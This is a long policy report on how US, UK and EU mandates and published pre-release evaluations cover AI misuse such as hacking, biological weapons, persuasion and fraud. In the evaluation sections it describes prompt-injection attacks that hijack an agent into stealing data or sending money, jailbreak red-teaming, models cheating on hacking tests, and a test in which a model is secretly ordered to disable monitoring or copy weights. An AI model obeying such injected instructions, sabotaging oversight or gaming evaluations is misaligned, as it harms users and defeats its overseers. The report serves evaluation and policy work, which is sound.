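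Under the voluntary part of the scheme, a developer can ask the government whether its model counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

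A model built for chemists that could design new toxins but barely write code would score poorly on a hacking benchmark, so it would never become a covered model, however dangerous it was. This gap in coverage matters less for most of the best-known models, because a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking is usually good at biology too. It is widest for specialised models and for models whose developers have deliberately weakened their hacking skills.

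The criterion for coverage doesn't necessarily limit what agencies test once they have access. The order does not list the tests to run in those 30 days, so officials could test for risks involving pathogens as well as computer networks. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service describes the window as time to test a model for offensive and defensive cyber uses, the natural reading of an order mostly about cybersecurity. It also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

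There is a reasonable case for secrecy, because developers would know how to stay just below a published threshold, and foreign governments would learn from a published test which hacking skills the NSA worries about. But secrecy also makes the review nearly useless as evidence for anyone outside it. If a model comes out and nobody mentions a federal review, the model may have scored below the threshold, the developer may have declined a review, or the review may have happened in private. A private auditor could not check whether a company should have submitted its model unless the government shared the threshold. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this secrecy with the EU's public criteria for classifying risk.

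The order does address fraud in one respect. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and the statutes it cites include those on identity fraud and wire fraud. This provision concerns prosecution after a crime and gives nobody a reason to test whether a model would help someone commit fraud.

### What is known of the August framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but kept it private. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so observers had expected it to be published. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September.

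Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended a White House briefing on 4 August or heard about it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. A source told Fortune (2026) that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a definition. If these accounts are right, the framework may reach further than the order, because a model that helps to make a nerve agent surely presents a national security risk. Nobody outside the briefings can say how the two tests fit together.

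Axios reported that by September people in the industry still did not know who in government reviews the models or how to tell which ones are covered. One said that officials in effect rely on developers to recognise when they are making a new frontier model.

The reported definition leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. These include leading Chinese systems, and a source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) suggested that a framework dependent on developers' goodwill towards Washington was never likely to reach them. The omission matters especially for misuse, because a criminal can remove a downloaded model's refusals and nobody can monitor how he uses it. In early August, the administration was considering adding open models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) in the conservative Daily Signal.

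Although the reviews are voluntary, a developer may not feel entirely free to decline one after what happened to Anthropic in June. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the government effectively took two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on their security before they returned.

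### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to four layers of checks. The text appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). In the third layer, each company works with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

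The first layer covers those controls, so it determines what the auditor examines. It commits companies to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and to ensure that models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways". The other two layers are an internal team that checks the controls and a board committee that oversees everyone.

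The Accord therefore names three areas in which misuse is possible, but it never mentions misuse. Biosecurity and chemical threats imply it, since the usual fear is of a person who wants a weapon. On hacking, the only specific promise concerns models that break into systems when nobody wanted them to, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. That promise does not clearly cover a model that helps a customer break into a hospital, because the customer intended the break-in. The phrase "areas like" leaves room for other risks, including fraud, manipulation and sexual images, but an auditor who raised them would have no other wording in the Accord to rely on.

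The audit is also narrow because the Accord doesn't require the auditor to judge whether controls are adequate. Controls can operate as the company intended and still be too weak. The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes, though the companies promise to meet and agree on standards.

According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards for their internal controls. The White House's statement described controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" so that the models do not access systems unexpectedly. As reported, the statement did not mention monitoring capabilities, the part of the original promise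 most relevant to misuse. This may only be loose summary, but the wording shifts the audit's focus further towards unintended behaviour.

Earlier White House pledges, made in 2023 under President Biden, were more direct. Leading developers promised internal and external testing in areas including "misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns". The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gave biology and cybersecurity as examples of national security concerns. The pledges did not require an audit, but an outside tester who wanted to study fraud could have cited them.

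### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further than any of this. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with four co-sponsors, two from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to committees on 23 July, and it was still pending there in early September.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the state definition of catastrophic risk but changes the weapons clause. It adds cyber weapons to the four kinds already listed and replaces "expert-level" help with "assistance that is not publicly available". The ransomware gang would probably fall within this definition even if it supervised the model at every step, because the weapons clause has no condition about oversight. The bill does not define "cyber weapon". Software that locks a hospital's records seems to qualify,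 but a well-written email that tricks a nurse into giving up her password might not.

The bill provides for two kinds of check. The first is an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. It applies to developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The bill expressly gives the auditor access to personnel and systems, so it would be easier than in Illinois to argue for running tests on a model.

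The second applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would have to retain a federally licensed assessor to judge whether their framework and safeguards are adequate. This addresses the weakness in Illinois, where two companies can set very different thresholds and both pass. The assessor would report at least every six months and have to describe the scope of the work and any limits on access.

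The safeguards are adequate only if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor would have to weigh benefits such as faster drug discovery against risks such as a small chance of an epidemic, and no auditing profession has an agreed method for that. A very useful model could also pass with weaker safeguards than a less useful one. That is economically defensible, but readers could not tell from a pass alone how dangerous a model was.

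The bill covers no more everyday crime than the state laws do, although it is broader in other ways. Its definition does not mention manipulation or sexual images, and it has the same limits on theft by deception.

### How the government institutes came to focus on security

The UK and US institutes test models by agreement with developers, so their remits show what a government wants to know rather than what it can compel a company to reveal. Both institutes used to have broader concerns.

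The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to examine models that could assist with weapons or hacking, and to study effects on society and loss of control. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle added that it would not look at freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias. The institute also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Its later research agenda includes AI's influence on people's beliefs and behaviour.

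In Britain, "security" therefore includes ordinary crime. The UK institute's remit is the only one of these mandates that names both fraud and sexual abuse as subjects for testing, but it does not require any developer to allow those tests.

In the United States, "safety" has come to mean national security. Biden's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, October 2023), opened with a warning about "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation" as well as threats to national security. The Commerce Department then created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every leading developer.

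Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also asked the center to assess foreign AI systems, including for hidden back doors. A month later, the US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gave the center a leading part in evaluating national security risks from frontier models, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service sees Executive Order 14409 as continuing an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security.

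Much of this is political, because ministers in both countries wanted to keep their institutes out of disputes over bias and speech, and testing for disinformation would involve them in those disputes. Governments also have a practical reason, since they hold secrets about weapons and employ people cleared to read them, and can therefore run tests that no private firm can. A bank, for example, can check whether a chatbot helps people forge payslips, but not whether its advice on uranium enrichment is correct.

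That justifies having the institutes test for weapons risks, but in the United States no federal mandate expressly assigns testing for fraud, manipulation or sexual images to anyone else.

### Five kinds of misuse under each mandate

In the table, "named" means the text or official remit mentions the risk, "implied" means its wording is broad enough to include the risk, and "absent" means neither is true. The table omits the August framework because its text is unpublished.

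| Mandate | CBRN | Cyber | Manipulation | Fraud | Sexual-abuse imagery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, California and New York laws | Named | Named, if the model acts without meaningful oversight | Absent | Implied by "theft by false pretense", on the same condition | Absent |
| EU Code of Practice | Named | Named | Named | Implied by the search for further risks | Named as an example, but not one of the four |
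| Commission's evaluation power | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied, if systemic | Implied, if systemic |
| Executive Order 14409 (model review) | Absent | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| White House Accord | Biological and chemical named; the rest implied by "areas like" | Named | Implied by "areas like" | Implied by "areas like" | Implied by "areas like" |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Named | Named, including attacks that people direct | Absent | Implied, as in the state laws | Absent |
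| UK AI Security Institute | Chemical and biological named | Named | Named in its research agenda | Named | Named |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Named | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent |

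## What published evaluations have examined

Outside evaluators have tested new models mainly for two of the five kinds of misuse in that table: hacking and help with biological weapons. The results appear in the system card, a report that a developer issues with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. They also appear on the evaluator's own website, where the developer does not write the summary.

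OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, is one of the fullest recent accounts. It covers outside work on biology, hacking and attempts to get round the model's safeguards. It also covers assessments by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, but these concern what Astra might do on its own initiative, so they are mainly evidence about unintended behaviour.

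### The 32-step attack on a simulated network

One of AISI's hacking tests, "The Last Ones", is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

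These figures imply that the seven failed attempts got through about 18 steps each, which might be far enough to steal something in a real network. But ten attempts is a small sample, and with three successes the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, puzzles that require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023 and has had to keep building harder tests.

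OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the range. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the network had no active defences to detect the intruder and lock it out. A bank with a good security team would be a much harder target than the range, but a small charity might not be. In May, AISI reported that both models had substantially exceeded its earlier estimates of how fast hacking ability was growing, and that it was unclear whether this was a new, faster trend.

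AISI also sees hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, which includes range testing by AISI, Anthropic likewise attributes any hacking skill to general gains. The company did not train the model specifically for hacking. A developer's assurance that it never trained a model to hack therefore gives an auditor little evidence that the model lacks the skill.

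Scores like these can be too low or too high. Evaluators usually cap the computing power a model can use on each attempt, and AISI found that raising the cap changes how capable the model appears, so a low score may partly reflect a low cap. AISI also found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and undetected cheating would make a score too high.

Open models, whose refusals a misuser can remove, are not far behind closed models at hacking. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open model it had tested for hacking, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released in the first nine months of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays this short, safeguards on a closed model give defenders perhaps half a year before criminals can get the same skills without safeguards. AISI and the US Center for AI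 Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested Kimi K3, another open model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

### Irregular's tests of Astra

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes three sets of hacking tests that it ran for OpenAI. The most realistic, FrontierCyber, uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model gets a goal, such as running its own code on a database server, and has to find a way to break in.

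Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 63 per cent of the challenges that Irregular predicted would be easy, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top group, "Elite". Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that Irregular's predictions of difficulty are rough.

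The second set consists of long attacks that require planning and recovery from mistakes. Astra's average success rate on these was 59 per cent, up from 27. The third set tests single skills. Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52 per cent of the time at avoiding detection, almost the same as its predecessor. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' tests, lists an earlier outside assessment of the same three skills by Pattern Labs. Repeating a test design makes it easier to see which skills are improving. Someone misusing Astra would probably break in more often than before but be caught about as often.

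Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". It also found that the model's offensive ability did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which have the strongest protections. That limit matters because OpenAI's rating of the model depends on its ability to attack hardened targets.

### Who established that Astra was Critical

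OpenAI gives a model its highest rating for hacking, Critical, if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Astra is the first model the company has rated Critical.

The evidence on hardened targets came from OpenAI's own experts. They had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, with up to 64 helper agents, and supervised it without giving it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It gained higher privileges on the operating system within 12 hours.

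Irregular therefore confirmed that Astra was much better at hacking than its predecessor, but did not confirm the part of the finding that makes a model Critical. The two sets of results may be compatible, since Irregular does not state how long its attempts lasted and the two companies may mean different things by "hardened". Readers cannot tell whether they are, because OpenAI has withheld the names of the products while their makers fix the flaws.

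In this case OpenAI rated its model more dangerous than the outside evidence alone would have required, and the rating obliged it to add safeguards even for internal use. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public benchmark of known browser flaws, but OpenAI warned that some of them might have been in the model's training data. On flaws disclosed after that data ended, Astra ran its own code in 31.5 per cent of cases.

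Irregular is the only outside evaluator of Astra's hacking ability named in the card. For GPT-5.5, which OpenAI did not rate as Critical, OpenAI included separate sections on hacking evaluations by Irregular and two government institutes, CAISI and AISI. The institutes may have tested Astra's hacking ability privately, but the public has fewer outside assessments of Astra, the more dangerous model.

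### Biology, and the missing chemistry

The non-profit SecureBio is the only outside evaluator of Astra's biological skills that OpenAI names. It tested a pre-release version and a "helpful-only" version, from which OpenAI had removed the refusals, with the filters that normally block dangerous answers switched off.

When SecureBio ran its virology troubleshooting test on Astra, the model scored 57.8 per cent, the highest score the organisation had seen. OpenAI ran the same test itself and got a similar result, 55.8 per cent. Thirty-six expert virologists had averaged 22.1 per cent. However, Astra did only about as well as its predecessor on a test of knowledge of human pathogens, and worse on another of SecureBio's tests.

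Progress was clearer on longer tasks. SecureBio asked the helpful-only version to rebuild biological AI tools from published papers, and it reached 83 per cent of the published performance, compared with 69 per cent for its predecessor. In October 2026 AISI published its own study of whether coding agents can do this. If they can, the common safeguard of giving dangerous biological tools only to approved researchers is weaker, because anyone else could have an agent rebuild them.

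SecureBio also tested Astra on strategies for evading biological screening. One of Astra's answers was the first to earn full marks, but SecureBio's experts doubted that it was efficient or reliable enough to work in practice. Computer tests also cannot show whether a novice could carry out the work by hand. That requires a laboratory trial with people.

OpenAI gives a model its second-highest rating, High, if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Astra passed the company's marks on three of four tests:

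| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | OpenAI's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passed the third test only because OpenAI cautiously counted every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI also treats the High rating as a precaution that later laboratory studies might overturn.

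OpenAI judged that Astra is not Critical in biology, meaning that it could not help an expert create a new and highly dangerous threat. This judgement deserves more outside scrutiny, because if it is wrong, the model has too few safeguards. OpenAI relied on four tests, and Astra scored below the mark on all of them. It came closest in predicting which variants of a harmless virus shell would package properly (0.528 against a mark of 0.600). Scientists from other organisations supplied data and advised on the marks, but OpenAI ran the tests and made the final decision on the marks. It calls them preliminary and acknowledges that three of the four were difficult to set. The card's summary of SecureBio's work does not include a view on whether Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.

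There is even less evidence on chemical weapons. OpenAI puts biology and chemistry in a single category and uses its biology tests to rate both, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. None of the ten tests in this part of the card covers chemical weapons, and the card names no outside evaluator for them. The Illinois law, the EU Code and the White House Accord all mention chemical threats, so an auditor working under any of them would have very little evidence here to rely on.

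Some of Anthropic's judgements also depend on earlier ones. It treats Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. It considers the model no riskier in this respect than its Mythos 5, so it applies the same protections as for Opus 4.8. That decision is reasonable if the assessment of Mythos 5 was right, so an auditor would need to check that assessment first.

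### Whether the safeguards hold

SecureBio also tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for its predecessor, and answered 95.3 per cent of harmless ones. Astra scored much higher in OpenAI's own refusal test, which did not include the extra filters, responding safely to 99.8 per cent of severe biological requests and 97 per cent of those with both good and bad uses.

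The gap probably reflects a disagreement about what the model should refuse. OpenAI measured Astra against its own policy, while SecureBio decided for itself which requests were too dangerous to answer. The two tests also used different questions, so the gap doesn't show that either is mistaken. An auditor who checks only whether a model follows the developer's policy would see OpenAI's number but not SecureBio's. SecureBio has noted that the answers a model should have withheld vary a good deal in risk, so the 17 per cent that got through are not all equally serious.

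Four private firms, which OpenAI does not name, looked for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. OpenAI reports that they found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria, which include both how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks and how much it degrades the model's skill.

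OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks, and the company then took steps to counter them. Much of its internal testing drew on Astra's private reasoning and the wording of the safeguard policies, neither of which is public. The four firms' result is therefore reassuring about attackers with similar access and time, but less so about a determined group with months to work. AISI demonstrated this risk in February 2026, when it published an automated technique for producing jailbreaks that can defeat the best-defended systems.

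Safeguards also differ between versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model that the company released in two forms. Fable, the version for the general public, has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A test of Fable's refusals therefore provides little evidence of what a customer could do with Mythos.

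### Persuasion

Outside evidence on manipulation, the third kind of misuse, comes more from research on AI in general than from tests of particular new models. In December 2025 AISI published large-scale experiments in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people. It had earlier studied whether chatbots inform or mislead voters.

Part of the reason is probably practical. A test that consists of questions for a model can run overnight, but a persuasion experiment has to measure many people's opinions before and after a conversation, which is hard to arrange in the few days an outside evaluator often gets before a release.

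Developers also disagree about whether to track manipulation as a risk. OpenAI no longer does, and the severe-risk section of the Astra card covers only biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. xAI assesses its models for manipulation, according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk, and the misuse section of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets levels for it, as it does for weapons and hacking. Because the EU Code covers manipulation, companies that sign it will usually have to either find outside evaluators who can work quickly or give evaluators longer access before release.

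### Fraud, sexual images and surveillance

AISI has the broadest remit on ordinary crime, and it has begun to develop tests for fraud. In early 2026 it published a method for measuring how far text-based models can assist with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. An international exercise in 2025 worked on ways to test AI agents for fraud and for leaks of sensitive information. AISI has also created a benchmark that tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, covering text and speech and five languages. This is relevant to the fraud ring that calls pensioners in their grandchildren's voices, because a suspicious pensioner might ask whether the caller is an AI.

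Evaluators can use this work to test for fraud, but they do not yet routinely do so for new models. All of AISI's 2026 posts with a frontier model's name in the title are about either hacking or unintended behaviour.

OpenAI ran its own fraud tests on Astra and reports that, when acting as an agent, the model responds more safely than its predecessor to requests to commit fraud. Its benchmarks for the GPT-6 models also cover sexual content involving minors. These tests measure how often a model breaks the company's rules in difficult conversations, not how much more money a gang could steal with the model's help. The card contains no outside check of the tests.

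The closest thing in the card to an outside test of fraud comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack. Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that Astra would read while working for a user, to see whether they could make it steal data or send money. In this kind of misuse, a third party hijacks the agent, and the victim is often the user. Across 1,810 attacks, Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. The test does not show whether Astra would help a user commit fraud.

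AISI has described how it works with the government and experts to prevent people from creating and spreading sexual images of children. Testing models directly for this risk is unusually difficult because a model that failed would produce an illegal image. Evaluators can test indirectly, for example by checking whether the model recognises and refuses such requests in words.

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind tracks surveillance as a severe risk, and no outside assessment in the Astra card and no post in AISI's index up to late October 2026 is about it. A model that can read millions of messages and pick out a government's critics would be useful to a secret police force. It would need no skill in hacking or biology, so the tests described above would not detect the danger.

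### Misuse by insiders and governments

OpenAI considers insiders and governments when it plans for misuse. Its analysis of biological and chemical threats covers state programmes and insiders as well as lone attackers and armed groups. Its analysis of hacking covers people who steal a trusted customer's account and approved customers who exceed their permissions.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write a demonstration attack under standard access, and 92 per cent under the access given to approved security workers. The added access helps defenders prove that a flaw is real, but it would be equally useful to someone who stole a defender's password. OpenAI requires approved users to turn on stronger account security. It does not report an outside test of what someone could do with a stolen account.

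The most relevant evidence on misuse by employees comes from a test that OpenAI designed for another purpose. OpenAI gave Astra an ordinary coding task along with a secret order to sabotage the company, for example by disabling monitoring or copying protected model weights. A dishonest engineer might give a model the same order. A monitor built for the test, which could see everything Astra did, caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI's everyday monitoring system sometimes failed to give the sabotage top priority, the level that triggers an immediate alert to the security team.

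The comparison with a dishonest engineer is imperfect, because OpenAI removed the secret order from the record before showing it to the monitors. With a real insider, a monitor would normally see the order, which ought to make detection easier. But the monitoring that OpenAI describes for customers checks whether an agent exceeds its user's instructions, and an agent that copies model weights because an engineer told it to is following instructions. Whether a monitor would flag it depends on whether the developer has also set the monitor to check for misuse by the developer's own staff.

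AISI has stress-tested the internal monitors of leading AI companies and published early lessons in July 2026. This is the closest its published work comes to an outside check on insiders, although such monitors exist mainly to catch misbehaving models.

Published evaluations have examined misuse by governments less. OpenAI limits access for certain high-risk organisations and countries, a measure aimed at hostile states. Neither the Astra card nor AISI's index includes a test of whether a model would help a government misuse its power over its own people. Government institutes are poorly suited to run such tests, because the minister who funds them might be the one responsible for the misuse. The state laws do not encourage auditors to run them either, because they exclude the federal government's lawful activity.

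### Evaluators and domains

The table lists the main outside work on misuse described above. It includes the state of the safeguards where the evaluator or developer has made it clear.

| Model | Evaluator | Misuse domain | Type of test | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | Hacking | Capability | Results |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI, CAISI, Irregular | Hacking | Capability | Sections in the system card; AISI also published its own account |
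| Claude Opus 5 | AISI | Hacking | Capability | Section in the system card |
| GLM-5.2 and other open models | AISI | Hacking | Capability | Results |
| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | Hacking | Capability | Preliminary results |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | Hacking | Capability | Results; technical details withheld |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Biology | Capability, filters off | Scores |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Biology | Safeguard, protections on | Scores |
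| GPT-6 Astra | Four unnamed firms | Jailbreaks, including for hacking | Safeguard, protections on | Overall finding only |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | Hijacking agents to steal data or money | Safeguard, protections on | Results |
| Conversational AI in general | AISI | Persuasion | Experiments on persuasion | Study in *Science* |
| Text-based models in general | AISI | Fraud and cybercrime | Capability | Method |

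### What developers leave out

A developer decides which outside evaluations to mention in a system card and how to summarise them. Irregular and OpenAI have both described Irregular's evaluation of Astra, so their accounts can be compared. The main numbers agree, and OpenAI disclosed the unfavourable fact that Astra had found serious flaws in widely used products. But it left out Irregular's conclusion that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems. It also mentioned attacks on browsers without saying that Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections for the test. The first omission makes the model look safer and the second makes it look more dangerous, so they show no consistent slant.

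Even detailed model reports leave out parts of the method. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three spring 2025 reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against a reporting framework called STREAM, to see what developers include and omit about their chemical and biological tests. These reports were among the most detailed available, so the results may not hold for companies that publish less.

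Some findings should stay private. A full account of how Astra broke into a database would help criminals until the database's makers had repaired it, and a list of the biological questions that got past Astra's filters would help people misuse it. OpenAI bases its public description of Astra's safeguards on a longer internal report, which it has withheld partly because attackers could use the details. Its leaders relied on that internal report when they decided the safeguards were good enough for release, so the public cannot read the full case for the published decision.

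Evaluators can keep their methods secret and still publish other information. Irregular published how many attacks succeeded, at what level of difficulty and with what limits, and withheld only the details that would help someone repeat them. OpenAI could have done much the same for the four firms that looked for jailbreaks by naming them and reporting how many days they worked and which kinds of misuse they tried, since none of that would help an attacker much.

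Results can also be published long after testing. AISI began evaluating models in November 2023 and published some individual results before its first public analysis of the trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, came out in December 2025. A missing result may therefore mean only that the evaluator has not finished. An auditor with access to the developer's records could find out why a result is missing and tell the public the reason without revealing the result.

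## Capability tests, safeguard tests and commercial assurance

Almost all published evaluations of Astra and its rivals were capability tests or safeguard tests. Business customers mostly rely on commercial assurance, which includes certificates and accountants' reports on how a company runs its products. A model can do well in all three, but each result means something different.

A single request illustrates the difference. A man with no laboratory training tells a model he is trying to grow a dangerous virus, describes what keeps going wrong, and asks how to fix it.

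### Can the model help him?

A capability test checks whether the model could give the man correct and useful advice. Evaluators usually work in this order:

1. They ask specialists which parts of the work defeat most people, and write questions about those parts. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment.
2. They remove the model's refusals and switch off the filters around it.
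3. They give the model the tools and computing power that a capable user would have.
4. They score its answers, often against those of human experts, and compare the result with a threshold that the developer has set.

The questions, the scoring and the computing budget stay fixed. The man plays no part because the evaluators write the prompts, and they usually know how to ask a good question.

A low score is reassuring because it means the model gave little useful help under those conditions. A high score means the model could give the advice, but it doesn't show that the version on sale would give it or that the man could follow it.

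### Will the product refuse him?

In a safeguard test, evaluators use the model as customers get it, with its refusals, filters and monitoring in place. They pose as a malicious user and try to get harmful advice, first by asking directly and then by disguising the request or spreading it over a long conversation. They also ask harmless questions that a biology student might ask, to check that the model doesn't block misuse simply by refusing everything.

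In a safeguard test, evaluators keep constant the safeguards, the list of requests the model should refuse, and the simulated attacker's skill, time and money. A pass means that attackers with those resources did not get the model to answer those requests. The model may still be capable of answering them, and a more patient attacker may still succeed.

Developers usually test a model's capabilities before its safeguards. As the Frontier Model Forum describes the process, a developer first checks whether the model crosses a capability threshold, and has to apply and assess special safeguards only if it does. So if the first test underestimates the model, nobody may test the safeguards.

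### What a certificate tells a business customer

Suppose the man sends the same question to an airline's customer service agent, which runs on the same model. The airline wants an agent that gives correct answers about flights, keeps passengers' data private and doesn't embarrass the company. Commercial assurance assesses how well a supplier meets needs like these. Assessors take the product and its intended use as fixed, and a pass means the supplier has the controls the standard requires.

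A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on a service provider's controls. It always covers security, and the company can add availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The accountant might check that no other customer can read the man's conversation, but would have no reason to check whether the model answered him.

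ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation. According to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), it establishes policies, governance structures and management processes. Certification is therefore evidence of how a company makes decisions about AI. A company could use those processes to manage misuse, but the certificate would not show how the model responds to questions about viruses.

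AIUC-1 comes closer to testing what a model does. It is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and its July 2026 text accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. The standard treats reliability, data protection, attacks on the agent and misuse by its users separately, and the evidence it calls for differs a good deal between them:

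| Area | What AIUC-1 calls for | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Safeguards against invented facts and unauthorised actions | Outside tests at least every three months |
| Data protection | Policies on customer data, limits on the agent's access, safeguards against leaks | The company's policies and settings |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack the agent) and jailbreaks | Attack testing, monitoring and input filters | Outside tests at least every three months |
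| Offensive, biased or off-topic answers | Filters and monitoring | Outside tests at least every three months |
| Cyber misuse | Guardrails, which the company may "implement or document" | The model developer's test results |
| CBRN misuse | The same | The same |

The last two rows matter most for the man with the virus. For both kinds of misuse, AIUC says a company should have the developer's test results on capabilities and mitigations as evidence, and may add its own monitoring and blocking. An airline could apparently meet the CBRN clause by filing the relevant part of the developer's system card. The certificate would then rely on the developer's assessment, even if the developer had underestimated what its model can do.

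The airline's agent would probably still refuse the man's request, because AIUC-1 calls for tests of whether an agent strays outside its purpose. It would refuse to advise a passenger with a headache for the same reason. Its refusal shows that the airline has kept the agent on topic, but is not evidence about the underlying model, which the man can reach through other products.

This division of labour is sensible in itself, because a customer such as an airline has no virologists, and it would be wasteful for every business customer to repeat the developer's biology tests. AIUC-1 also calls for outside tests of any further dangers that a company chooses to add to its own list of risks, as a bank might do with fraud.

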